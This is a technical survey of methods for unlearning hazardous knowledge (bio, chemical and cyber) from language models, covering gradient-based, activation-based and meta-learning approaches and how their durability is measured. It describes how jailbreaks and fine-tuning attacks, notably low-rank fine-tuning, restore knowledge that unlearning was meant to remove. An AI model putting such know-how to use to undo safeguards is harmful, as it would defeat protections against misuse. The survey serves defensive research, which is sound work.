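# Weight-space and activation-space methods for unlearning harmful knowledge in language models

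## What unlearning is, and what it means to work on weights or on activations

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. It first attracted interest as a response to privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data even after a model has learned from it. Researchers now also apply it to harmful knowledge, because large language models learn facts from internet text that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) defines the goal for this use as a model that no longer exhibits or retains what a collection of unwanted examples demonstrates, but still performs as well as before on unrelated tasks.

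Papers on unlearning usually describe a method as working on either the model's weights or its activations. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that define the model. Activations are the vectors the model computes as it reads a text, so they differ from one text to the next. A few lines of algebra show how much the two categories of method overlap.

### Why remove knowledge when a model can refuse

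The main safeguard in use is to train models, largely on human judgements of their answers, to refuse requests for dangerous help. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, objected that adversaries can get past the refusal with specially built prompts (jailbreaks) because the model still has the answer. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue more generally that popular kinds of safety training teach a model to stop using an ability without removing it. The ability can return by accident when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small, specialised dataset) for a harmless purpose. If the knowledge had been removed, the model could not disclose it even when the refusal failed.

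An alternative to unlearning is to keep dangerous text out of the training data, but for a model that already exists, this would mean repeating all of pretraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, considered that impractical given the size of the datasets. Li and colleagues added that adversaries may put the information back by fine-tuning. This second objection also applies to unlearning, which is why the field worries so much about durability.

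How durable unlearning must be depends on what outsiders can do with the model. People who can only send prompts cannot change the weights, but some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which customers send in data and the company trains a copy of the model on it. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, point out that this fine-tuning can undo unlearning even in a closed model, and that developers run the same risk when they continue training their own model, even without an adversary. The company can repeat the unlearning before it serves the resulting model. A developer that releases the weights loses this option, because anyone can download them and train them privately, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Researchers use the term tamper resistance for how well a safeguard survives such changes to the weights.

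Removal also has problems. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild dangerous knowledge by recombining harmless facts it has kept. Much of this knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Li and colleagues suggested serving the unlearned model to the general public and the full model to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

### The objective, and the simplest ways to pursue it

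Both halves of the goal need some text to stand for them. The forget set, $D_f$, stands for the knowledge to remove; for biology, Li and colleagues used a collection of relevant research papers. The retain set, $D_r$, stands for the abilities to keep, and is often just a sample of Wikipedia. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the problem as

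$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the model's weights. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as its behaviour on the retain set deteriorates, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between forgetting and this damage. Many methods differ mainly in their choice of $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$.

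Gradient ascent is the most basic choice. Ordinary training lowers a loss that measures how improbable the next word of a text is under the model. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, with $\lambda$ at zero, which makes that text less probable. Because the loss has no upper limit, the procedure keeps changing the model long after it has stopped producing the unwanted text, and Fan and colleagues note that this often ends in collapse. Gradient difference combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set.

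Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with the missing ceiling directly. As Fan and colleagues give it, the forget loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant the developer picks. Write $\rho$ for the ratio of the two probabilities. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. At the start $\rho = 1$, the factor is 1, and NPO does exactly what gradient ascent does. As the text becomes less probable the factor shrinks towards zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, a passage whose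 probability has fallen about ten-trillion-fold (not hard over a few hundred words, since the probabilities of the words multiply) exerts roughly a tenth of its original pull.

Fan and colleagues found that NPO still damages free-form writing far more than multiple-choice scores suggest. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO are the natural baselines for the methods that follow. All three work at the level of outputs, because their losses depend only on the probabilities the model gives to text.

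### Why a weight update is made of activations

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers. Such a layer takes an activation vector $a$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, and passes on $s = Wa$. Written out for one entry, $s_i = \sum_j W_{ij}a_j$. The weight $W_{ij}$ can affect the loss $L$ only through $s_i$, and it does so in proportion to $a_j$. So if $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, $g_i = \partial L/\partial s_i$, the chain rule gives

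$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i a_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_W L = g\,a^\top$$

For each token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product of two vectors, $g_t$ and the activation $a_t$. These gradients add up over a batch, so a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\Delta W = -\eta\sum_t g_t a_t^\top$. Sondej and Yang observe that this update has low rank in practice, because most tokens contribute gradients close to zero.

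What does this step do to some other text, one that nobody meant to touch? Call its activation at the same layer $a'$. The layer's output on it changes by

$$\Delta W a' = -\eta \sum_t (a_t \cdot a')\, g_t$$

If $a'$ is orthogonal to every activation in the forget batch, the output does not change at all. If it points in much the same direction, the change comes through almost at full strength. Collateral damage in weight space is therefore, to a large degree, a matter of overlap in activation space, even for a method like gradient ascent whose designers never mention activations. (The optimisers in common use rescale each entry of the update, which blurs this form without removing the dependence.)

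The updates that unlearn different facts can overlap heavily. Sondej and Yang compared the update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" with the corresponding updates for other sentences, and found that it also unlearns Madrid as the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly as it unlearns Paris as the capital of France. One of many ways to make the word "Paris" less likely is to disrupt the model's representation of what "capital" means, which can also affect facts about other capitals.

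### Three questions behind the two labels

If every weight update contains activations, the labels "weight-based" and "activation-based" are less informative than they seem. It helps to ask separately in what terms a method's designers state the target, what they edit, and in what terms they limit the damage to everything else.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside their benchmark, changes a model's weights using a training objective defined on its activations. One term of the objective pushes the activation vectors at a chosen layer towards a meaningless direction on hazardous text. A retain term penalises changes in activations on harmless text. Ordinary gradient descent updates the weights, and the developer ends up with a model file of the usual kind.

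By contrast, K-FADE, the method of McKinney and colleagues, first defines both its target and its retain constraint in terms of outputs. The target is to make the forget text improbable, and the constraint limits the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the old and new models' predictions on the retain set. McKinney and colleagues then use the curvature of that divergence to convert the limit into a penalty on each direction of weight change, and update the weights with that penalty taken into account.

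Steering is at the activation end of the range. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as finding a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept, then adding a vector along that direction to the model's activations while it generates text. The weights don't change, and the operator can switch the intervention off. This is convenient for a company that hosts its own model, but nearly useless as a safeguard for open-weight release, because the downloaded weights still contain the harmful knowledge.

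| Method | Target | What changes | Limit on damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection | Activations on forget text | Weights | Activations on retain text |
| K-FADE | Output probabilities on forget text | Weights | Outputs on retain text, converted into a price on weight changes |
| Steering | A direction in activation space | Activations, during each use | Often no separate term; the choice of layer, direction and strength does the work |

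In this report, a weight-space method is one whose objective, constraint or simulated attack concerns changes to the weights. An activation-space method is one whose objective or edit concerns internal activations, even if training then changes the weights. RMU and steering are therefore activation-space methods, and K-FADE is a weight-space method. Some methods fit both definitions. For instance, Fan and colleagues classify tampering attack resistance (TAR) as a representation method because it builds on RMU, but its distinctive feature is that it simulates later fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

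### How researchers measure success

The standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), by Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so guessing scores 25%. A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors to the dangerous material, its components and closely related topics. Some evidence suggests that this proxy works. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. They also caution that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, since the model may know the facts but lack the reasoning to combine them.

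Researchers usually check retained ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many academic subjects. Its average can hide large losses in individual subjects. Li and colleagues' method barely changed the overall score but sharply lowered the results in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the knowledge it was meant to remove. Researchers therefore also measure how far the model has changed on ordinary text. Sondej and Yang track the loss on Wikipedia articles. McKinney and colleagues compute the KL divergence between the old and new models on answers to 30,000 everyday instructions. They found that three unlearned versions of one model scored within a point of each other on MMLU, but their divergences differed by more than a factor of two.

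None of these numbers measures how durable the unlearning is. For that, researchers use the relearning test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much of the knowledge returns. In the simplest version, the fine-tuning data come from the forget set. Fan and colleagues do this for 100 steps, and separately fine-tune on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Both restore some of the lost accuracy, but fine-tuning on the forget set restores more.

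This version has a weakness, because a model that answers correctly after seeing the forget set again may have learned the facts afresh. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, divided them into five parts, unlearned all five, fine-tuned on four and tested on the fifth. Training on four-fifths of such facts cannot teach the remaining fifth, so any accuracy that returns must come from information that was still in the weights. As a check, they ran the same fine-tuning on a model that had never seen one of their datasets, which pairs invented names with random birth years, and its best accuracy on the held-out part was 31.2%. Sondej and Yang have since adopted the same 80/20 design.

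### Hidden or removed

A model that scores 25% on WMDP might have lost the knowledge, or it might have the knowledge and fail to use it on multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger give the distinction a precise form. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the information if and only if

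$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had truly removed the date, the resulting weights would not differ in any predictable way between that world and ours. Anything weaker is hiding.

Multiple-choice accuracy cannot show which of the two has happened. After Fan and colleagues unlearned biosecurity text from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the NPO version scored 28% on WMDP and the RMU version 27%. But NPO had lowered the scores the model gave all four answer letters together and left it writing nonsense, whereas RMU had mostly changed how the letters ranked. When another model judged free-form answers, 16% of the RMU model's answers still contained the correct fact, compared with 2% for NPO and 70% for the original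 model.

Examining a model's activations gives only limited evidence of whether unlearning removed knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of their unlearned models. The probes' accuracy was barely above chance, which they took as a sign that the knowledge was not merely masked. Deeb and Roger replied that probes can only detect what is present in the activations, and that people had jailbroken RMU models on which probes fail.

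In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) unlearned well-known concepts such as Harry Potter from two models, using gradient difference and a preference method, then restored parts of the original models one at a time. Restoring the weights where factual knowledge is thought to be stored recovered almost nothing, which suggests that unlearning had hardly altered them. Restoring the activations that select and carry this knowledge brought the models' predictions most of the way back to their original values, with a recovery score above 0.9 out of 1. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because activations copied from the original model may bring some of the answer with them.

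The relearning test gives the most direct evidence. Deeb and Roger applied it to gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, for facts the model had learned in pretraining. In every case, held-out accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. But when they taught a model the invented birth years by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, gradient difference and wrong-answer training held up much better, with recovery below 35%. A benchmark that first teaches the model the facts it will later unlearn may therefore make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

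Later work has not changed the general conclusion. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed gradient-based methods up to mid-2026 and found none that achieves what they call true forgetting. Their standard is demanding, though, because it requires the unlearned model to be equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

The 80/20 test also cannot prove that knowledge was removed. If accuracy returns, the knowledge was hidden, but if it does not, the knowledge may still be there. For instance, the method may have hidden each fact in a different place, so that recovering some facts does not recover the rest. Nor does the test work for skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may not strictly require removal, and that making knowledge hard enough to reach might be enough.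 How hard it must be to reach depends on who holds the weights and how much fine-tuning they can do.

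## Training against future fine-tuning: meta-learning methods

Anyone who has an unlearned model's weights can fine-tune them, and in most relearning tests this restores much of the knowledge. Meta-learning methods aim to train the model so that such fine-tuning fails. An inner loop fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on hazardous text, as an adversary would. An outer loop then measures how much knowledge the copy has recovered and updates the original weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less.

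*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for training models to resist future fine-tuning. It pointed out that a user can delete an open model's safety filter by removing a few lines of code, and that licences and access rules stop working once the weights leak, as those of Meta's Llama did. The only place left for a safeguard is then in the weights themselves.

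Their aim was modest. They wanted to make harmful fine-tuning so expensive that an adversary would do as well to start from a model with random weights. For an adversary with $n$ training examples, they measure the head start that the pretrained weights $\theta$ give over random weights $\theta^r$:

$$\mathcal{E}^n(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

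Here $f$ ranges over the fine-tuning procedures the adversary has the resources to run, and $M$ is the score on the harmful task. The safeguard succeeds if $\mathcal{E}^n$ is zero or less. This is a weaker standard than removal as Deeb and Roger define it, because the information may still be in the weights, provided that extracting it takes about as many resources as learning it from scratch.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to keep its ability to identify a person's profession but lose its ability to identify their gender. With 16 simulated fine-tuning steps in the inner loop, an adversary who tried 50 different fine-tuning runs of up to 1,000 steps did barely better at identifying gender than with random weights. An older method that removes the information without simulating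 fine-tuning made no visible difference to the adversary's results. This is good evidence that the inner loop helps, but it comes from a toy problem. They left larger models and adversaries who train small added modules instead of the whole network to future work.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to large language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), has two phases. The first is an ordinary unlearning step that does not need to be durable. For hazardous knowledge, this step assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards these vectors at every layer. The model also continues ordinary training on harmless text during this step.

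The second phase is the meta-learning. Write $A(\theta)$ for the weights that result when an adversary applies fine-tuning procedure $A$ to the weights $\theta$. TAR solves

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}(A(\theta); D_{\mathrm{TR}})\big] + \lambda_r\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of simulated attacks and $D_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is hazardous text that the simulated adversary has not trained on. The first term depends on the weights after the attack, and this distinguishes TAR from the methods of the previous section. For biology, $\mathcal{A}$ contains six attacks, made from three arrangements of training text and two learning rates. Each lasts 64 steps and updates all the weights.

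The obvious choice for $\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}$ would be the adversary's own loss with the sign reversed, as Henderson and colleagues had done. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this could make training diverge. Even when they capped the loss, the model ended up in a state where the adversary's loss was enormous for the first few steps and then fell quickly. They therefore maximise the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack:

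$$\ell_{\mathrm{TR}} = \sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ as the next one. This is smallest when the model treats every token in its vocabulary as equally likely. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, such a model has a loss of about 11.8 on any text whatever, so an adversary at that point has made no progress. Under this objective the simulated adversary's loss eventually stayed high along the whole 64 steps.

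The retain term combines the ordinary language-modelling loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations after the first phase. In the 2024 experiments, removing the distance component lowered the score on harmless MMLU subjects from 54.9% to 49.6%.

What remains is to compute the gradient. Suppose the attack is one step of gradient descent on the adversary's loss $\ell_a$, so that $A(\theta) = \theta - \alpha \nabla \ell_a(\theta)$. By the chain rule,

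$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\mathrm{TR}}(A(\theta)) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 \ell_a(\theta)\big)\, \nabla \ell_{\mathrm{TR}}\big|_{A(\theta)}$$

The matrix $\nabla^2 \ell_a$ is the Hessian of the adversary's loss, with one row and one column for every weight in the model. A 64-step attack produces a product of 64 such factors, which TAR replaces with the identity matrix. TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model, computes the gradient of $\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}$ at the copy's weights, and applies that gradient to the original model. This first-order update moves the original weights in a direction that would have made the fine-tuned copy worse for the attacker, but it ignores how changing the starting weights would alter the path of fine-tuning.

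TAR also keeps computation manageable by reusing the points along a single 64-step attack as shorter attacks. It collects gradients from several of these points (every fourth, for instance) instead of running a new attack for each length.

### What TAR achieved, and at what cost

The first version of the paper tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported that it resisted nearly all of them, including some that ran for 5,000 steps. The supposedly harmless retain data later turned out to contain a good deal of hazardous text, and a bug in the data-loading software had made the test attacks present their examples in orders the model had already seen in training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the examples. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) cleaned the data,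 retrained the models and reduced the claimed resistance from thousands of steps to hundreds. Most attacks in the corrected tests last 500 steps.

The results below are for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a separate TAR model for each domain. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other domains. The MMLU scores exclude the subjects closest to the hazardous domain.

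| Domain | WMDP, original | WMDP, TAR | WMDP, TAR after fine-tuning | MMLU, original | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The four unlearning methods in the paper's main comparison all had biology accuracy above 61% after fine-tuning. Adapted versions of two earlier methods that also train against fine-tuning ended lower, at 50.6% and 28.3%, but did more damage to general ability, with MMLU scores of 49.1% and 27.2%. TAR lowers MMLU by about ten points, which is a lot for a developer who wants people to use the model. The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ controls this tradeoff. Lowering it from 4 to 1 raised biology TAR's MMLU score to 62.5%, but accuracy after fine-tuning also rose, to 39.9%. The lower weight seems better for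 many purposes, though the paper's main results use the higher one.

When an attack fails to restore the hazardous knowledge, it usually leaves the model bad at everything else too. For example, in an ablation that left out the first phase, the biology model scored 47.3% on WMDP before any attack and 35.5% on average afterwards, so fine-tuning on hazardous text made it worse at hazardous questions. A low score from a damaged model is weak evidence that the information is gone.

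Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they hold the attacker responsible for keeping the model useful during an attack. They concede that an honest user whose data happened to include some hazardous text would suffer the same damage. Fine-tuning on clean data did not cause this damage. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

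The training ran on eight A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The paper doesn't report the total training time, but the algorithm allows a rough estimate of the computation. TAR makes 750 outer updates, each after 64 simulated steps, for a total of 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning to resist attacks of 500 steps. If the developer measures $\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}$ at every fourth step, each outer update takes about 80 gradient computations, compared with two for gradient difference. Shortening the inner loop would reduce the computation, but when Tamirisa and colleagues varied its length between 8 and 64 steps, longer simulations kept the adversary's loss high for longer. They list the computation needed to scale to larger models among the method's limitations.

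### MUDMAN: changing fewer weights

Much of TAR's damage to general ability comes from updates that help with forgetting but hurt other abilities. TAR relies on the retain term to repair that damage during training. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent it in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. They reason that pretraining has left the weights close to optimal, so any unnecessary change is likely to break something that took a lot of computing to learn.

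Their main device, disruption masking, treats each weight separately. Let $g_u$ be the gradient that unlearning would apply to a weight and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss for the same weight. The update uses

$$g = m\, g_u$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 if the product $g_u\, g_r$ is positive and 0 if it is not. A weight therefore changes only when the two gradients agree in sign.

A small step of size $\eta$ changes the retain loss by approximately $-\eta \sum_i g_i\, g_{r,i}$, summing over the weights. The mask keeps only the weights for which $g_i\, g_{r,i}$ is positive, so to a first approximation, unlearning can only lower the retain loss. This approximation holds only for small steps, and only as far as the retain gradient is representative. The gradient from a single batch would be too noisy, so MUDMAN takes the signs from a running average over many batches.

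The other two components are normalisation and meta-learning. Unlearning gradients shrink late in training, which slows unlearning, so MUDMAN divides them by their overall norm to keep their strength constant. Its meta-learning component trains one simulated adversary alongside the main model, whereas TAR runs a fresh attack before each update. At each step, MUDMAN trains the adversary a little more on the forget set, computes the unlearning gradient on the adversary, masks that gradient and applies it to the main model. It periodically replaces the adversary with a new copy of the main model.

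Sondej and colleagues also suggest why meta-learning might help, which earlier papers had left unexplained. Ordinary unlearning may only make the harmful parts of a network dormant. A dormant part contributes nothing to the output, so its gradient is close to zero and further unlearning barely changes it. The simulated adversary reactivates the dormant part, and the gradient can then change it. The paper does not test this hypothesis directly, but the hypothesis fits the first-order shortcut well. The shortcut applies the adversary's gradient to the original model, which would help because the original model's own gradient misses the dormant parts.

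For the same reason, the method trains only the first layer of each MLP, which switches individual neurons on or off. Once a neuron is off, gradients no longer flow through it in either direction, so relearning cannot easily switch it back on.

The experiments used three models of 14 million, 135 million and about one billion parameters. One task was to unlearn Python programming while keeping ordinary English, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge that gives clear measurements. The other used biology text. For each method, an automated search ran hundreds of trials, each with a fixed amount of unlearning followed by a fixed amount of relearning, and rejected any trial that damaged the model too much. In the WMDP experiment, the limit was a one-point fall in MMLU, far less than TAR lost in its own paper.

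Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%. When they removed the components one at a time, disruption masking, which does not simulate fine-tuning, accounted for most of that gain in every setting. Meta-learning and normalisation clearly helped on WMDP. They usually helped on the other tasks too, but in a few cases the method did as well without one of them.

To make the methods comparable, Sondej and colleagues rewrote TAR to use a single loop and left out its first phase. It is hard to tell how much this handicapped TAR. In the 2024 version of the TAR paper, leaving out the first phase raised average biology accuracy after fine-tuning from 31.3% to 46.9%, but in the corrected version it made almost no difference. The models Sondej and colleagues tested were also small, and the WMDP score without unlearning was only 43.5%, less than 20 points above guessing.

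### Sharpness-aware minimisation: one step instead of many

TAR and MUDMAN both simulate fine-tuning step by step. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the simulation with a single worst-case change to the weights. They borrow the technique from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which researchers developed to help models generalise to new data. Their objective is

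$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta + \delta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The adversary chooses a change $\delta$, of length at most $\rho$, that undoes as much of the forgetting as possible. The developer looks for weights at which even the best such change achieves little. (Latent adversarial training applies a similar idea to activations instead of weights.)

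For small $\rho$ the loss is roughly linear in $\delta$, and the worst change has a simple form:

$$\delta^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2}$$

Training therefore goes as follows. Compute the gradient of the forget loss, shift the weights by $\delta^*$, compute the gradient again at the shifted point, and apply this second gradient to the original weights. As in TAR, this ignores the Hessian term, and SAM is in effect a meta-learning method whose inner loop lasts one step. Substituting $\delta^*$ back into the loss shows what it rewards:

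$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2$$

The extra term penalises steepness, so training favours flat regions where moving the weights a little does not bring the knowledge back.

Fan, Jia and colleagues tested this with NPO on the biology part of WMDP, using Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few examples from the forget set. In terms of WMDP accuracy, where lower is better, the results were:

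| Fine-tuning after unlearning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |

SAM slows relearning considerably when the fine-tuning is very light, but less as the number of examples grows. It lowered MMLU by two points, though both versions scored only 42 to 44%. Using random weight changes instead of worst-case ones also helped (35% after one pass over 20 examples), as did averaging the weights during training (31%). Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from flatness in general. SAM also improved gradient difference and RMU, and *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) has since applied it to models that handle both images and text, to make the erasure of hallucinations withstand relearning.

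SAM needs far less computation than TAR. It adds one gradient computation to each training step, for a total of three, while TAR needs about 80. It is unclear whether NPO with SAM protects a model as well as TAR does, because the main experiments by Fan, Jia and colleagues compare SAM with the plain versions of NPO, gradient difference and RMU, and do not include TAR. Comparing the two papers' results would not settle the question either, since TAR was tested against 500 steps of fine-tuning and SAM against fine-tuning on a few dozen examples.

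### Fine-tuning that nobody rehearsed

The main objection to these methods is that a developer can only train against the attacks they think of. TAR's objective averages over the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$ and includes no term for attacks outside that set. An adversary who has the weights can use one of those instead.

TAR's own results support the objection. The 35.2% average for biology is not typical of the 26 attacks behind it. Eighteen left WMDP accuracy at 30% or below, close to guessing, while the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. The safeguard mostly held against attacks nearly eight times as long as the rehearsals, and against attacks using biology text from a source not used in training. All eight of the more successful attacks updated the weights differently from the rehearsals, through a different optimiser, learning rate, learning-rate schedule or type of fine-tuning.

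TAR failed most clearly against low-rank fine-tuning. This method freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, which limits the change to each layer to a few directions. People use it widely because it needs much less memory than full fine-tuning. TAR's inner loop had simulated only full fine-tuning. In two low-rank tests, the biology model returned to 68% and 62%, against 70.5% for the original model. Chemistry returned to 38% and 32% and cybersecurity to 36% and 34%, well short of full recovery but above the averages for those domains. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in the 2024 version of the paper that TAR was not robust to this kind of fine-tuning, and later described its robustness as varying.

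Proponents of meta-learning reply that developers can add new attacks to the training set. An early version of TAR failed against adversaries who fine-tuned on harmless and hazardous text in sequence. When the developers added a 64-step attack of this type to the inner loop, accuracy after the 500-step versions fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Average accuracy across all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two of the 26 were of the new type, and they can explain little more than two points of that fall. The rest must have come from attacks that the change did not target. This is the best evidence for meta-learning, because it suggests that training against a moderately varied set of attacks could protect against many others outside the set.

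Tamirisa and colleagues expected that future work could easily fix the method's most important weakness, its vulnerability to low-rank fine-tuning, but every attack in the corrected version's inner loop is still full fine-tuning. Each added attack also gives the developer more to simulate, and the developer has to choose the attacks before releasing the weights.

MUDMAN's tests do not resolve the objection either. They all used supervised fine-tuning, and the automated search picked the settings that did best against the same relearning procedure used for the final scores. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge the narrow choice of attacks, and name Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts as a way to find out whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

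In principle, SAM is better because its worst case covers every direction in weight space, whatever the method of fine-tuning. In experiments by Fan, Jia and colleagues, it also helped when the later fine-tuning used news articles, school mathematics or film reviews instead of hazardous text. But SAM covers those directions only over a very short distance. The experiments set the radius $\rho$ to 0.01, which, spread evenly over seven billion weights, moves each by about one ten-millionth. A tenfold larger value interfered with the unlearning. Fine-tuning can move the weights much further, so any protection against those larger changes must come from flatness that happens to extend beyond the radius.

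## Using curvature to limit the damage: Hessian approximations

TAR and sharpness-aware minimisation leave the Hessian out of their updates because it is too large to compute. Another group of weight-space methods uses an approximate Hessian to suppress harmful knowledge while changing everything else as little as possible, which TAR did badly. These methods do not try to stop someone from restoring the knowledge later.

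As the example of Paris and Madrid showed, a weight change that makes one text less probable can also alter the model's answers to other questions, and some changes do this far more than others. In ordinary unlearning, the developer finds out how much harm a change does only by trying it, because the retain loss rises only after a step has done some harm. The developer can use curvature to estimate the harm before taking the step.

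We need the curvature of the retain loss, as well as its slope, to estimate how much a weight change damages the model. Suppose we measure damage as the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the changed model's. At the original weights this divergence is zero, its minimum, so its slope is zero in every direction and a first-order approximation predicts no damage from any small change. Small changes differ in how sharply the divergence curves upwards, which only the second derivatives measure.

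### Influence functions: estimating a retrained model

The use of curvature in unlearning comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how a model's weights would differ if some examples had been missing from its training data. Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017, as *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) recounts.

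Let $L$ be the total training loss, $L_f$ the part of it that comes from the forget set, and $\theta$ the weights that minimise $L$. Now reduce the importance of the forget examples by a fraction $\epsilon$. The new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$ satisfies

$$\nabla L(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\, \nabla L_f(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\theta'(0) = \nabla L_f(\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$. If we follow this straight line as far as $\epsilon = 1$, where the forget examples no longer count at all, we get

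$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} \approx \theta + H^{-1} \nabla L_f(\theta)$$

This is gradient ascent on the forget set, except that the inverse Hessian rescales the gradient first.

A model with one parameter shows how well this can work. If we fit $\theta$ by least squares to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ for each point, we get their average, 4. Without the 10, we would get 2. Each point contributes 1 to the second derivative, so $H = 4$, and the gradient of the forget loss at $\theta = 4$ is $4 - 10 = -6$. The formula gives $4 - 6/4 = 2.5$, which is three quarters of the way from 4 to 2. If we count only the curvature of the three points we are keeping, $H = 3$ and the formula gives exactly 2.

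Language models satisfy few of the assumptions behind this result. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss is not quadratic. *GUARD* (2025) adds that the Hessian at a language model's weights is often indefinite, so the loss curves downwards in some directions. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step, so in those directions the formula would strengthen the model's memory of the forget set.

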